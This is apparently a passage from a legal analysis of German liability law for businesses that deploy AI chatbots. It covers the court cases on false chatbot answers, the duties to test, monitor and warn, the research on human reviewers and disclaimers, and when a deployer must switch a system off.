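The OLG Hamm allowed an appeal to the BGH, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) still listed the judgment as not final in the summer. Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). That appeal goes to the OLG München and ends there, because the BGH does not hear appeals in interim injunction proceedings. The same limit applies to the Berlin and Aachen cases. The parties in those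 three cases would have to bring full proceedings to get a BGH ruling, so the Hamm case is the shortest route to one.

A BGH judgment on the clinic would come from the First Civil Senate, which handles unfair competition, not the Sixth, which handles most tort cases. The First Senate has recently been strict with businesses that leave their communication to others. According to *Trust is not enough* (Pemsel 2026), the senate tightened a retailer's liability for unlawful advertisements that Google had placed on other websites (I ZR 28/25). If the senate agrees that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own acts, it can dismiss the appeal without reviewing the passage on pre-launch precautions. Deployers would then know they are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers about the business, but would learn nothing more about how much testing is enough.

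### How far the decisions reach

| Decision | AI system | Area of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG Kiel, February 2024 | Software assigning register notices | Company reputation | Injunction |
| LG Frankfurt, September 2025 | Google's AI Overviews | Antitrust | Injunction refused |
| LG Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok | Reputation of an association | Interim injunction |
| OLG Hamm, May 2026 | Clinic's chatbot | Unfair competition | Injunction and €260 |
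| LG München I, May 2026 | Google's AI Overviews | Company reputation | Interim injunction |
| LG Berlin II, June 2026 | Google's AI functions | Trade marks, unfair competition | Injunction refused |
| LG Aachen, September 2026 | Google's AI Mode | Personal reputation | Interim injunction |

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees different courts reaching the same result in these cases under different statutes. This holds for what a business publishes through an AI system, except in the Berlin case, which he does not discuss. But in all seven cases the claimants wanted someone to stop spreading a text. Other recent German rulings on AI have even less to do with injury. The LG Köln prohibited Snapchat from using what people type into its chatbot for advertising without a legal basis (Pfitzer 2026, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*), and LG München I (2026) barred a company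 from copying songs to train a music generator.

Google and the makers of Grok are also unusual defendants because they control the models that write their answers. The Munich court relied on that control when it held that only Google could influence the algorithms. A hardware chain that rents a chatbot cannot retrain it. Like the clinic, it can only set instructions, install filters or switch the chatbot off. The Hamm court considered this enough control, so its reasoning applies to the chain, while the Munich reasoning applies only in part.

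No published German judgment appears to have awarded damages for a physical injury that an AI system caused. This absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because German courts publish only a small share of their judgments and insurers settle many injury claims. Also, when a car with assistance software hits someone, the keeper is liable without fault, so a court can award damages without examining the software. Still, anyone predicting such a judgment has to rely on the general law and on the passage in the Hamm judgment about precautions before launch.

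### Why the safety duty returns

An injunction does not require fault, so the Munich court only had to find that the overview was Google's own statement and was unlawful. Damages under § 823(1) do require fault, and treating the output as the deployer's own act does not establish that the deployer was careless. A chatbot cannot be careless, so the carelessness has to lie in something people at the business did or failed to do, such as launching it untested or ignoring a complaint. The standard for carelessness is the same as for the safety duty.

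For physical harm, the duty matters even earlier in the analysis. The visitor who mixed two cleaning products on the chatbot's advice was injured indirectly, so the hardware chain acted unlawfully only if it breached a duty. This would be true even if the answer counted as the chain's own statement. A manufacturer's instructions are its own statements too, and courts still ask whether it should have known they were dangerous.

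Claims for damages in the existing cases would raise the same issue. If the Aachen professor sued, he would have a strong case from the day Google rejected his complaint, because Google then knew of the error and left it in place. For the weeks before that, he would have to show what Google should have done to prevent a mistake that nobody had reported. A patient who booked a treatment at the clinic because of the false titles could claim under § 9(2) of the Unfair Competition Act. Since 2022, that provision has given consumers damages for misleading acts, but only if the business acted intentionally or negligently. Under the Hamm court's alternative reasoning, the clinic was negligent.

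The duty can matter again even after a claimant has won an injunction. The Hamm order threatens a fine for each *culpable* breach. If the filter fails and the chatbot again calls Dr. Rick a specialist, the court will have to decide whether the clinic did what could reasonably be expected to prevent it.

If the visitor sued over the injury to their lungs, a court could follow the Hamm judges' steps. It would ask whether the chain should have expected the question, how serious a wrong answer could be, and how easily the chain could have prevented it. Customers of a hardware shop do ask which cleaning products they can combine, the gas can kill, and the chain could have had the chatbot refer all such questions to the product label. If the visitor had asked about an obscure reaction between a wood stain and a pond treatment, the chain would have a much better defence. How the chain had tested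 the chatbot and what it had done with the results would then matter.

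## The duty to test and monitor

No published German judgment describes how a business must monitor an AI system in operation. A court deciding this will probably start from older rules on watching for danger. Anyone who controls a tree, playground or path must inspect it at suitable intervals, and manufacturers must monitor their products after sale. Anyone who receives a report of a specific danger must investigate it, regardless of their usual routine.

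### Inspection at intervals

A town cannot know which of its street trees will drop a branch, but it can inspect them. Since a 1965 judgment, the BGH has required towns to check their trees visually as a routine. An expert must examine a tree in detail only if the inspector sees a warning sign such as dead wood, fungus or a cavity. Routine checks can therefore be quick, as long as someone follows up on what the inspector finds.

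Courts usually set the interval between inspections with the help of an expert and trade guidelines. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm asks for two tree checks a year, one with the leaves on and one without, because foliage hides cracks and a bare crown does not show which wood is dead. The guidelines of the FLL, a German landscaping research society, base the interval on the tree's age and condition and on how busy the place is, and allow up to three years. For playgrounds, the European standard EN 1176 provides for frequent checks for broken glass and vandalism, a check of wear and stability every one to three months, and a full inspection at least once a year.

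In winter, the person responsible for a road has to monitor the weather and grit as conditions require, which may mean more than once a day. She may wait, though, while snow is falling so heavily that it would cover the grit at once.

Courts expect closer attention where more people pass, where an accident would do more harm, where the people at risk cannot look after themselves, and where something has already gone wrong. The Bamberg judges considered parents arriving at the nursery. Courts also expect frequent checks for dangers that can arise at any moment, like the grape in the Kiel furniture store.

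A chatbot is more like the store floor than the tree. Trees decay slowly, so a tree that is sound in April will usually be sound in June, whereas a chatbot can answer a question correctly and get the same question wrong an hour later. The inspection intervals for trees therefore don't work for AI, but the reasons behind them still apply and support three steps.

The first duty is to test the chatbot before launch on questions customers are likely to ask. This follows closely from precedent, since playground operators must check the slide before opening, and the Hamm judges thought the cosmetic clinic should have tested its chatbot. But if 300 test questions produce no wrong answer, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1% (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests), and only for questions like those in the test. A chatbot that answers 100,000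 questions a year could still get nearly 1,000 of them wrong.

Requiring deployers to test again after every model update would also be close to precedent. The FLL guidelines provide for extra inspections after events such as storms or building work near the roots, because the tree's condition may have changed since the last check. Similarly, when a provider replaces the model behind a chatbot, the answers may change even though the name and web page stay the same. Rerunning a few hundred saved test questions after each change would be the deployer's equivalent of an extra tree inspection.

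The remaining step is to sample real answers while the chatbot is in use. The invented pharmacy chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, ten of them with a wrong dose. If an employee checks 300 answers picked at random from the whole year, the chance of finding at least one wrong dose is about 3%. If she picks her 300 from the 5,000 answers that mention a dose, the chance is about 46%, and with 1,300 of them it reaches 95%. These figures hold only if she recognises every wrong dose she reads. The principle that checks should concentrate where the danger is greatest is well established, but the number of answers to check is not, and a claimant who argued that the pharmacy should have read 1,300 answers instead of 300 would depend on an expert.

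### Watching a product after it is sold

In 1940 the Reichsgericht decided a case about a wholesaler who imported taxi parts from the United States and assembled the cars in Germany. The brakes had a design flaw that the wholesaler could not have recognised at first. Schwenzer (1987), in *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, an article on manufacturers' duties to warn and recall, explains that he was still liable for a later accident because customers' complaints had accumulated by then. Once he could recognise the danger, he had to do what could fairly be expected of him to avert it.

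The wholesaler only had to read his post. In 1981 the BGH required more of manufacturers, in two cases about fungicides that had not deteriorated since sale but to which a fungus had become resistant. The judges held that manufacturers of mass-produced goods must watch for harmful properties that are not yet known, find out about dangerous consequences of use, and keep up with science and technology in their field. German lawyers call it passive monitoring when a manufacturer collects and evaluates complaints, and active monitoring when it searches for danger itself, for example in trade journals and accident reports. Since 1981, according to Schwenzer, lawyers have generally recognised monitoring as a separate duty alongside those for design, production and instructions.

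The BGH's Honda judgment of 9 December 1986 (VI ZR 65/86) extended the duty to monitor to other firms' products. A motorcyclist had died after his Honda became unstable at high speed, and the suspected cause was a handlebar fairing made by another company. The court held that a manufacturer must monitor accessories it did not fit itself if the motorcycle needs them or was designed to take them, or if they are so common that an incompatibility would endanger many riders. The duty also applied to Honda's German sales company, which had built nothing, because it was the foreign manufacturer's only representative in Germany.

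Körber and Effer-Uhe (2006), in *Referendarexamensklausur*, reversed the case for an exam question. Their fictional company has made the same fairing since 1998. In 2004 another firm releases a new motorcycle, and several serious accidents reveal that the fairing is dangerous on that motorcycle. The fairing maker now has a problem even though it has changed nothing. A business that sets up a chatbot carefully and then leaves it alone is in much the same position when the chatbot's provider releases a new model.

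Strictly, the product monitoring duty applies to manufacturers, while a deployer that runs a chatbot on its own website still controls the chatbot. The ordinary safety duty applies for as long as the chatbot runs, and it already requires the deployer to collect complaints. The product cases add the idea of looking for problems outside the business.

How far a court would take that idea probably depends on the danger. Reading the provider's safety notices takes almost no effort, so any deployer that ignored one would have a poor defence. A court could fairly expect a hospital to know when other hospitals report problems with the software that reads its scans. It would probably be unreasonable to expect a hardware chain to follow research papers on language models, although the chain could pay someone to do so.

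The Honda reasoning is stronger for combinations that the deployer has made itself. The hardware chain combines a rented model with its own product descriptions, stock data and a set of instructions. Each may be harmless alone, but together they may produce the wrong answer about bleach. In the Honda case, the manufacturer had to watch for the result even though riders had fitted the fairing, whereas the chain combined the parts itself.

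A tort duty for the chain to also report errors to the provider would be a stretch, though the idea has some support. Honda's German company received the news of accidents in Germany, and the chain is likewise the only company that hears from its own customers. EU product safety rules already require retailers to pass on information about dangerous goods. But the chain does not represent the provider, and someone whom the same model injures on another company's website would have to explain why the chain owed him anything. The provider has a much clearer duty to collect such reports and ask for them.

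### After a specific report

In the eBay judgment of 12 July 2007 (I ZR 18/04), the BGH held that the marketplace had to prevent similar offers only once it knew of a specific unlawful listing. It did not have to check every listing in advance, which would have threatened its business. The judges took "similar" to include the same title from a different seller, and thought eBay might also have to look through the reported seller's other listings. In March 2025 the Oberlandesgericht Frankfurt applied the same approach to Meta over fake videos on Facebook in which a well-known doctor appeared to advertise slimming products (16 W 10/25). After a report about one video, Meta had to find near-identical ones without being told about each.

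A case running since 2021 concerns how hard a platform must search. In a television discussion in 2010, the author Thilo Sarrazin got another guest's name wrong, and the Green politician Renate Künast told him that integration begins with a German remembering that name. Nicolaus (2026), in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*, traces an invented quotation to this remark. It has Künast saying that integration begins with Germans learning Turkish, and Facebook users have shared it for years as a picture with her photograph. Meta deleted the copies she reported, but others remained under different addresses. Schebitz (2026), in *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate*, compares reporting them one by one to a tiring race.

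The Landgericht Frankfurt ordered Meta in April 2022 to find and delete every variant and to pay Künast €10,000. In January 2024 the Oberlandesgericht upheld most of the order but not the payment, and both sides appealed to the BGH. Meta says software alone cannot recognise all the variants, so it would need moderators.

The BGH heard the case in February 2025, then suspended it to await a European Court of Justice judgment about the company Russmedia (Etteldorf 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes*). Somebody had placed an advertisement for sexual services on Russmedia's marketplace with the photographs and telephone number of a woman who had nothing to do with it. Russmedia removed the advertisement after she complained, but by then it had spread across the internet, according to Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), a law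 firm's bulletin. On 2 December 2025 the European Court of Justice held Russmedia responsible under data protection law, despite the liability privilege that generally protects companies that only host other people's content. The data protection commissioners of Berlin and Hamburg welcomed the ruling in *EuGH-Urteil in der Rechtssache Russmedia* (2025) as a considerable strengthening of the rights of those affected.

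The BGH heard the case (VI ZR 64/24) on 27 October 2026 but stayed it again and referred questions on six points to the European Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*. The judges asked whether a social network that publishes posts without editorial control is fully responsible for them under data protection law, and whether it can still rely on the privilege for hosts. They also asked whether automated searches for similar posts are enough or whether people must check the posts by hand. Künast's lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, told Nicolaus that he would have been happy with a judgment, but a European ruling in her favour would carry far more weight. Such references usually take more than a year.

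A win for Meta would probably not help AI deployers much. Meta's defence is that its posts come from users, but a chatbot's answers come from the deployer's own system. LG München I refused Google the privileges for hosts and search engines for that reason. If the European judges require even a host to search for variants of a falsehood, a deployer whose own system writes them will have to do at least as much. The deployer may have to search for them even if the judges do not require it of hosts.

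Suppose a customer tells the hardware chain that its chatbot recommended mixing bleach with a toilet cleaner. On the eBay reasoning, blocking that one answer is not enough. The chain should also rephrase the question, try other pairs of cleaning products, and check any other chatbot it runs on the same setup. These checks follow closely from precedent, but it would be a stretch to count every chemical error the chatbot could make as "similar". A language model can phrase one mistake in thousands of ways, far more than sellers have of offering a given film.

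A report can have an effect only if it reaches the company. On 29 July 2026, in *Meldebutton „Problem mit einem Produkt“ verstößt gegen DSA* (2026), OLG Bamberg objected to a platform's report button because its label mentioned only a "problem with a product". The court applied the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. That Act does not cover every company chatbot, but a judge applying the general duty could reason the same way. For example, a customer who has just breathed in chlorine gas should not have to report it under "delivery", "returns" or "vouchers". Reports also need to go to someone who can change the chatbot's settings or switch it off.

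The chain also needs logs, because its staff may be unable to reproduce the mistake without the exact question and answer. No older case requires anything quite like a record of every conversation, and data protection law limits how long a business may keep one. Keeping logs long enough to investigate complaints seems a modest requirement, and they will also matter as evidence. A duty to keep them for years would be hard to derive from the case law.

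### Does a human reviewer discharge the duty?

Many deployers have an employee check the system's output before it takes effect, and they will argue that this is enough precaution. The research on human review does not support such a general claim. Mayrhofer traces this research back to aviation, where pilots often failed to monitor the autopilot or accepted poor flight plans. In the experiment with physicians, correct advice raised accuracy from about 77% to about 90%, and wrong advice cut it to about 55%. On those figures, physicians did better with the system than without it as long as it was right more than about 63% of the time. But when it was wrong, they did worse than physicians who had never seen its advice, so their review was a weak safeguard against its errors.

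Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 45% for the most experienced. These specialists were doing their normal job, but the experiment included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers may be less alert to errors in practice, where they are rarer.

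*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were greatest when the task was to make a decision, which is what a reviewer does.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to review well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started to use AI to spot growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, a reviewer who was good enough at launch may no longer be so two years later.

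The recitals of the European Commission's abandoned proposal for an AI liability directive say that it was not meant to cover damage caused by a person who had merely taken an AI system's advice into account, because the victim could then trace the damage to a human act. Mayrhofer accepts that this is usually possible, but argues that the victim's real difficulty is showing that the person or business should have acted differently. Having a person approve the output without scrutiny does not remove that difficulty.

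A German court would probably treat the reviewer as one precaution among others and ask whether it worked. The closest precedent is the nursery case, in which the town still had to check on the Red Cross. A deployer that hands the checking to an employee is in a similar position. It can put answers it knows to be wrong into the review queue and count how many the reviewer stops. This method has no precedent in the case law, but it is inexpensive and gives the business more information than an instruction to review carefully.

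How many errors reviewers catch will differ from task to task. An employee with the product label in front of her can easily catch a wrong mixing instruction. One who sees only the chatbot's fluent answer, and has a few seconds to check it, will mostly judge whether it sounds right. If pharmacists did no better than the most experienced radiologists in the Cologne mammography experiment, review alone would let through more than half of the wrong doses.

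### A model the deployer only rents

Deployers can test a model that runs on someone else's servers, although they will often argue that they cannot inspect it. They can't examine its internal workings, and a court may not demand the impossible, but German courts have rarely required that kind of inspection. A tree inspector, for example, checks the tree by looking up from the ground. A hardware chain can ask a rented model questions and compare the answers with the product labels, even if the provider keeps the model's workings secret.

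The deployer also cannot easily rely on the rule that protects the cleaning company, whose vacuum cleaner had always worked. Everyone who rents a language model knows that it sometimes invents things, so the defect is not hidden, even if nobody can predict when it will appear. The taxi wholesaler of 1940 is a better comparison. He had not designed the brakes either, but he was liable because he had learned of the problem from complaints.

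The objection is stronger as a point about who can test at the lowest cost. A provider can examine a model once for thousands of customers, using specialists a small shop could not afford. It would be wasteful for each shop to repeat the provider's general tests of whether the model can do arithmetic or follow instructions. A sensible division would let the deployer rely on those results unless it has reason to doubt them, and require it to test the model with its own documents, instructions and customer questions, which the provider cannot see. For a small shop, this might take an afternoon before launch and an hour after each update.

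If a provider changes a model without telling the deployer, the deployer cannot know to retest it and has a good defence for the first wrong answers. That defence weakens if the deployer could have prevented the surprise. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time or announce changes in advance. A business that uses a chatbot for questions about medicines or chemicals, and didn't ask for either option when it was available, will find it hard to argue that retesting was impossible.

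## The duty to warn and instruct

Even a well-tested chatbot gives some wrong answers, and the cheapest way to deal with them is a line under the chat window such as "AI can make mistakes." Whether such a line satisfies the safety duty depends on rules that the BGH developed for products and installations. A warning has to be specific enough for people to act on, and it can satisfy the duty only for dangers that the business could not reasonably have removed or guarded against.

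### Sweet tea and a misplaced injection

In its judgment of 12 November 1991 (BGHZ 116, 60), the BGH held that manufacturers must warn of dangers from obvious misuse as well as from intended use. The case concerned sweetened instant tea, which parents gave to small children in plastic bottles the children could hold themselves. Some children sucked on the bottles for hours, often to fall asleep, and the sugar destroyed their teeth. The tea was harmless as an occasional drink, but a manufacturer could easily foresee that parents would leave the bottle in the cot.

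The judges also required the warning to stand out, so a manufacturer may not bury it among the preparation instructions and other product information. Where serious injury is possible, the warning must also explain the danger. A parent who reads only that the child should not keep the bottle, and not that constant sucking rots the teeth, has little reason to give up a habit that gets the child to sleep.

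The BGH had already found a warning on an anaesthetic too weak in 1972. A doctor injected the drug into an artery instead of a vein, and the patient needed an amputation. The company had warned against injecting it into an artery, but according to the summary in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, the court held the manufacturer liable because it had said too little about how dangerous the drug was and because doctors could not rule out hitting an artery by accident. The doctor's own negligence did not release the manufacturer.

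Austria's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a product marked "store dry". The court said those words warn of damage to the product but do not reveal that damp storage creates a fire risk (OGH 1992). Austrian decisions do not bind German courts, but the example fits the German rule well. The instruction was correct, but a buyer who did not mind a spoiled product had no reason to follow it.

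### The airbag: a safer design comes first

In the case of the BMW whose side airbags went off without a collision, the BGH also addressed the manufacturer's duty to warn drivers. A manufacturer may rely on a warning only if the state of science and technology offers no design that avoids the danger, or such a design would be unreasonable, and only if the product may be sold at all despite the danger. It must then warn of dangers that arise in intended use or obvious misuse, unless users generally know about them. If health is at stake, a serious suspicion of danger is enough to require a warning.

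The judges said this duty exists so that people can decide for themselves whether a product's advantages are worth its risks, and can counter the danger as far as possible. A warning about a faulty airbag mainly serves the first purpose, because a buyer can choose a different car but a driver cannot know which pothole will set off the airbag.

The Jena court had excused BMW because the company learned of the danger in this model only in August 2000, after selling the car, from a research report on 692 accidents. The BGH disagreed. The test is whether the knowledge was available to anyone, and BMW had recalled the previous model in 1999 for the same fault. BMW had changed the software and wrongly believed that the problem was solved, but the judges held that such a belief does not excuse a manufacturer that knew of the general risk. A deployer that adds a filter after a complaint, and then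 removes its warning because the filter seems to work, could be making the same mistake.

### The car wash: telling people what to do

On 7 March 2015 a conveyor belt was pulling three cars through an automatic car wash. The driver in front braked for no reason, and his car came off the belt and stopped. The belt pushed the second car into it and the third car into the second. The owner of the second car sued the car wash for €1,223.19.

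The BGH's *Haftung des Betreibers einer Auto-Waschstraße für Fahrzeugschäden* (2018) considered three precautions. Technical devices to prevent such collisions were not on the market. Constant video surveillance, or staff walking beside the belt, would have been possible but unreasonable, because these collisions happen at low speed, cause minor damage and are rare. There had been five in 46,700 washes in 2015. The remaining precaution was to tell customers how to behave. The judges held that an operator must do so where customers will foreseeably, even if seldom, break a rule on which everyone's safety depends. Complying with the recognised rules of technology did not remove this duty. The lower court had not established whether the operator had put up such instructions, so the BGH sent the case back. (The claim rested on a contract, but the judges applied the standard of the general safety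 duty.)

A later car-wash case shows how much the wording of a warning matters. In 2024 the BGH ruled against an operator whose car wash had torn the standard rear spoiler off a Range Rover, and the operator had to pay more than €3,200. A sign excluded liability for parts that were badly fastened or not standard, giving spoilers as an example, and a slip of paper below it read "No liability for add-on parts and rear spoilers!" The judges found both insufficient. The sign could even lead the owner of a car with a standard spoiler to believe that it was safe, and the slip did not make clear that it went further than the sign.

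In May 2025 the BGH decided for the operator of a car wash. IWW, a publisher of specialist newsletters, reports that a sign required customers to lock fuel and service flaps and to follow the car manufacturer's instructions for car washes (VII ZR 157/24). The fuel flap on the claimant's BMW could not be locked. He was responsible for acting on the sign before driving in, and the operator did not have to point out that his model lacked a lock.

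The slip in the 2024 case was about who would pay, while the sign in the 2025 case was about what to do. Many AI notices resemble the slip because company lawyers wrote them to prevent claims. But under § 309 no. 7 of the Civil Code, a business cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for carelessly causing injury to life, body or health, and a stranger has not agreed to any terms.

### Remove the danger, guard against it, then warn

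Together, the decisions set out the measures a business must take, in order. It must first remove the danger if that is possible and reasonable. If it is not, the business must guard against the danger with a barrier, a filter or a person who checks. Finally, it must warn of any danger that remains. EU law on machinery has long required manufacturers to follow the same three steps.

The order does not mean that one measure always replaces the next. The car-wash operator owed no barrier and no supervision, but still had to inform its customers. A hardware chain that filters its chatbot's answers may likewise have to warn of what the filter misses. But the chain cannot rely on a notice in place of a cheap filter. Having the chatbot refer every question about mixing cleaning products to the labels removes most of the danger at almost no cost, so if the chain left this out, a court would have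 little reason to ask how good the notice was.

The order matters even more for bystanders. A warning is meant to let people decide whether to take a risk, but a bystander makes no such decision and benefits only if the person who reads the warning acts on it. The child in the next room who breathes the chlorine gas has never seen the chat window, and the publishers in Munich and the professor in Aachen were harmed by what other people read about them. In the car wash case, the judges required an instruction to the first driver because it would have protected the second, but that protection still depended on the first driver's good sense.

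In the airbag case, the BGH mentioned the danger to third parties as well as to users when it explained why carmakers must prevent misfires by design. Its judgment on the hot-water appliance, on which Burckhardt (2013) commented, also includes uninvolved third parties among the people whose safety counts, although manufacturers need not provide for every careless use. A deployer therefore gains very little from warning users when its system, such as a program that writes about named people, can mainly hurt others.

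Sometimes the warning has to go to an intermediary. In 1998 the BGH required manufacturers and importers of fireworks that children could lawfully buy to print warnings that would stop shopkeepers from selling them to unsupervised primary-school children. A clinic that lets patients read an AI summary of their scans could similarly warn the doctor who will discuss the summary with them.

### "AI can make mistakes" in court

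No German court has yet published a decision on whether a standard AI notice is a sufficient precaution against physical injury. By the standards of the tea judgment, the usual notice is weak. It always appears in the same small type, whether the question is about paint or bleach, and it does not mention injury. Some versions also advise users to check important information, but do not specify which information is important or where to check it.

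The notice also tells users nothing new if it is general knowledge that chatbots make mistakes, and if it is not, four words without an example will hardly teach them.

Instead of relying on a notice, the cosmetic clinic in the Hamm case argued that the false specialist titles could not influence anyone's decision, because people know that chatbots err and would also look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The judges replied that the clinic had pointed to no such rule of experience and that none existed. In their view, a large share of consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer, because people generally regard machines as less prone to error than humans. They added that the clinic would hardly have chosen a chatbot to talk to its customers if customers distrusted chatbots.

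The last argument is not strong, since a business may install a chatbot simply to save on staff. The judges also cited no studies on trust, and the experiments described earlier found that people trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others. But the clinic's case depended on customers routinely discounting what a chatbot tells them about a doctor's training, and those experiments do not support that.

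In the Munich case, Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that an AI Overview draws on other people's pages, and know not to trust it blindly. LG München I compared the overview with a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement on its own, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview was likewise complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to open every link.

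Since the overview contained no such notice, the court did not have to decide what difference a clear one would have made. Its main argument, that whoever makes a statement remains responsible for it even if readers can check it, would also apply with a notice. A notice might still reduce the damage to a reputation, depending on whether it makes readers less likely to believe the accusation.

### What notices change in experiments

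Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. For some participants, the search engine's answers expressed doubt. When the doubt was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly, seemingly because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

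Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer more directly. Their 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer about relying on it, and others saw it with the uncertain passages highlighted or the final answer left out. These measures made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to rely on it. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding wrongly.

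The two studies allow a court to conclude that a notice can have some effect, so a deployer that shows none has left out something useful and inexpensive. But the effect depends on small differences in wording, and a notice that only makes people more suspicious in general also leads them to reject good advice. Both experiments were short, and the participants knew they were being studied. Someone who has seen the same grey line under a thousand correct answers probably gives it less attention than the participants did.

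A warning attached only to doubtful answers is also harder to provide than a permanent one, because the system has to recognise which answers are doubtful, and language models are often wrong without any sign of doubt. A deployer can avoid part of this problem by showing the warning whenever a question concerns doses, chemicals or electricity.

### When more people know

The Hamm court's 2026 finding about consumers can go out of date. Nobody has to warn adults that knives are sharp, and as more people catch chatbots in errors, a later court might well find that the public knows chatbots make them. A deployer could support this with a survey, which the clinic did not offer. The Berlin court in the perfume case already assumed that a reasonably observant user sees AI text in a search engine as a way of presenting other people's pages.

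This reply is persuasive when the user can see the mistake. An adult who follows a chatbot's advice to dry a wet phone in a hot oven has ignored a danger she could have seen for herself, and a court could reduce her damages for contributory negligence (§ 254 of the Civil Code) or find that the deployer owed her no warning. The reply is much less persuasive for a wrong dose or a false professional title, because users who know that some answers are wrong still don't know which ones.

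More accurate systems may also weaken the reply. Users of a chatbot that is wrong once in ten answers learn to check it. If it is wrong once in ten thousand, most users will never see an error, and checking every answer would waste their time. The public could then know that AI makes mistakes and still have good reason to believe the next answer.

### A warning for a pesticide adviser

The farm supplier that trained an open model to advise farmers on mixing pesticides cannot remove the danger by having the system refuse such questions, because the system's purpose is to answer them. The supplier can prevent much of the danger by checking each answer against a database of product labels. Some mixtures will not be in the database, and the warning is needed for those.

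Suppose a farmer asks whether he can put two concentrates in the same tank, and the database contains neither a permission nor a prohibition. A sufficient warning might contain the following:

- The specific risk. Some concentrates react with each other and can release poisonous gas or burn the skin.
- The situation. The labels of these two products do not cover this combination, so nothing has confirmed the system's answer.
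- The safe alternative. The farmer should apply the products separately, or call the supplier's adviser, whose number appears next to the warning.
- The people nearby. Nobody else should stand near the tank during filling, since a helper will not have read the screen.

The warning should appear above the answer, before any quantities, and only for combinations of products that call for it. If it also accompanied every reply about wheat prices, farmers would stop reading it. It has to appear again if the farmer replaces one of the products during the conversation.

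The supplier can test the warning cheaply by showing twenty farmers an answer it knows to be wrong, with the warning above it, and counting how many would still mix the products. If several would, the supplier knows the warning is not enough and should hold back the quantities until its adviser has approved the mixture.

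## The duty to stop: withdrawal, recall and shutdown

A warning protects people only if they can act on it and are likely to. Otherwise the person responsible may have to end the danger. A manufacturer does this by taking goods back, and an AI deployer by switching off all or part of a system. German courts have developed this duty mainly for manufacturers, whose dangerous goods are already in other people's hands. Most deployers still control their systems and can stop them, so the main question for them is when they must do so.

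### Who has to make the hospital beds safe

In May 2001 the federal regulator for medical devices issued recommendations on electric care beds, after some had caught fire and patients had become trapped in side rails. Bezirksregierung Arnsberg, a regional authority, blamed possible design faults, rails with the wrong dimensions and, in some cases, poor handling and maintenance.

A care fund, one of the statutory insurers for long-term care, had supplied such beds to people nursed at home. The manufacturer refused to pay for refitting them, so the fund did the work at its own expense and sued. It had no contract with the manufacturer, so it could rely only on tort law. On 16 December 2008 the BGH ruled against the fund (VI ZR 170/07). According to the summary in UV Recht & Reha Aktuell, the manufacturer had to counter the danger to patients, especially because the danger lay in the design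 and not in a few individual beds. But the patients' safety did not require the manufacturer to refit the beds, because social law already obliged the fund to repair or replace them. The court could expect the fund to do so once it knew of the danger and how to remove it.

The judges nevertheless accepted that a manufacturer's duty can go beyond warning, and they named two situations. Brenner (2025) discusses both in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, a dissertation on manufacturers' duties after sale. In the first, even a clear warning does not enable users to judge the danger and adjust to it, for example because a plug slips so easily into the wrong socket that people will keep making the mistake. In the second, the manufacturer has reason to think that users will ignore the warning, perhaps deliberately, and endanger other people. Brenner expects this where a product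 has worked well for years, so that each owner assumes their own is sound, and where people depend on a product they cannot afford to replace.

Critics object that this rewards unreasonable users, who get a free repair while those who obey the warning get nothing. Brenner replies that the duty depends on the behaviour a manufacturer must objectively expect from its customers as a group. Its purpose is to protect bystanders, and a later claim for damages against the user does not prevent a bystander's injury.

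According to Schwenzer and Schmidt's *Pflicht zum Rückruf fehlerhafter Produkte*, most German writers also regard a recall as a last resort. These writers consider how likely and how severe an injury is, how many people are at risk, and whether bystanders or small children are among them. If only property is in danger, a warning is usually enough, and if the only risk is financial loss, the manufacturer owes neither a warning nor a recall.

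A minority would decide by the type of defect. They argue that a manufacturer that sold badly designed goods has already broken its duty and should not escape responsibility by sending a letter. It might even profit by selling customers the parts for the repair. The usual answer is that a free repair gives buyers the sound product they paid for, which is a matter for their contract with the seller. The minority is more persuasive on incentives, but the dispute is largely about who pays, so it matters much less for a deployer that can change its own chatbot at little cost.

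The decision matters to deployers because they may be in the care fund's position. Suppose the provider of the clinic's scan-reading tool discovers that the tool misses one type of tumour, and tells every customer when this happens and how to work around it. The clinic has its own duty to treat its patients safely. On the BGH's reasoning, the provider can expect the clinic to act on the warning, and a clinic that carries on as before will have a poor defence.

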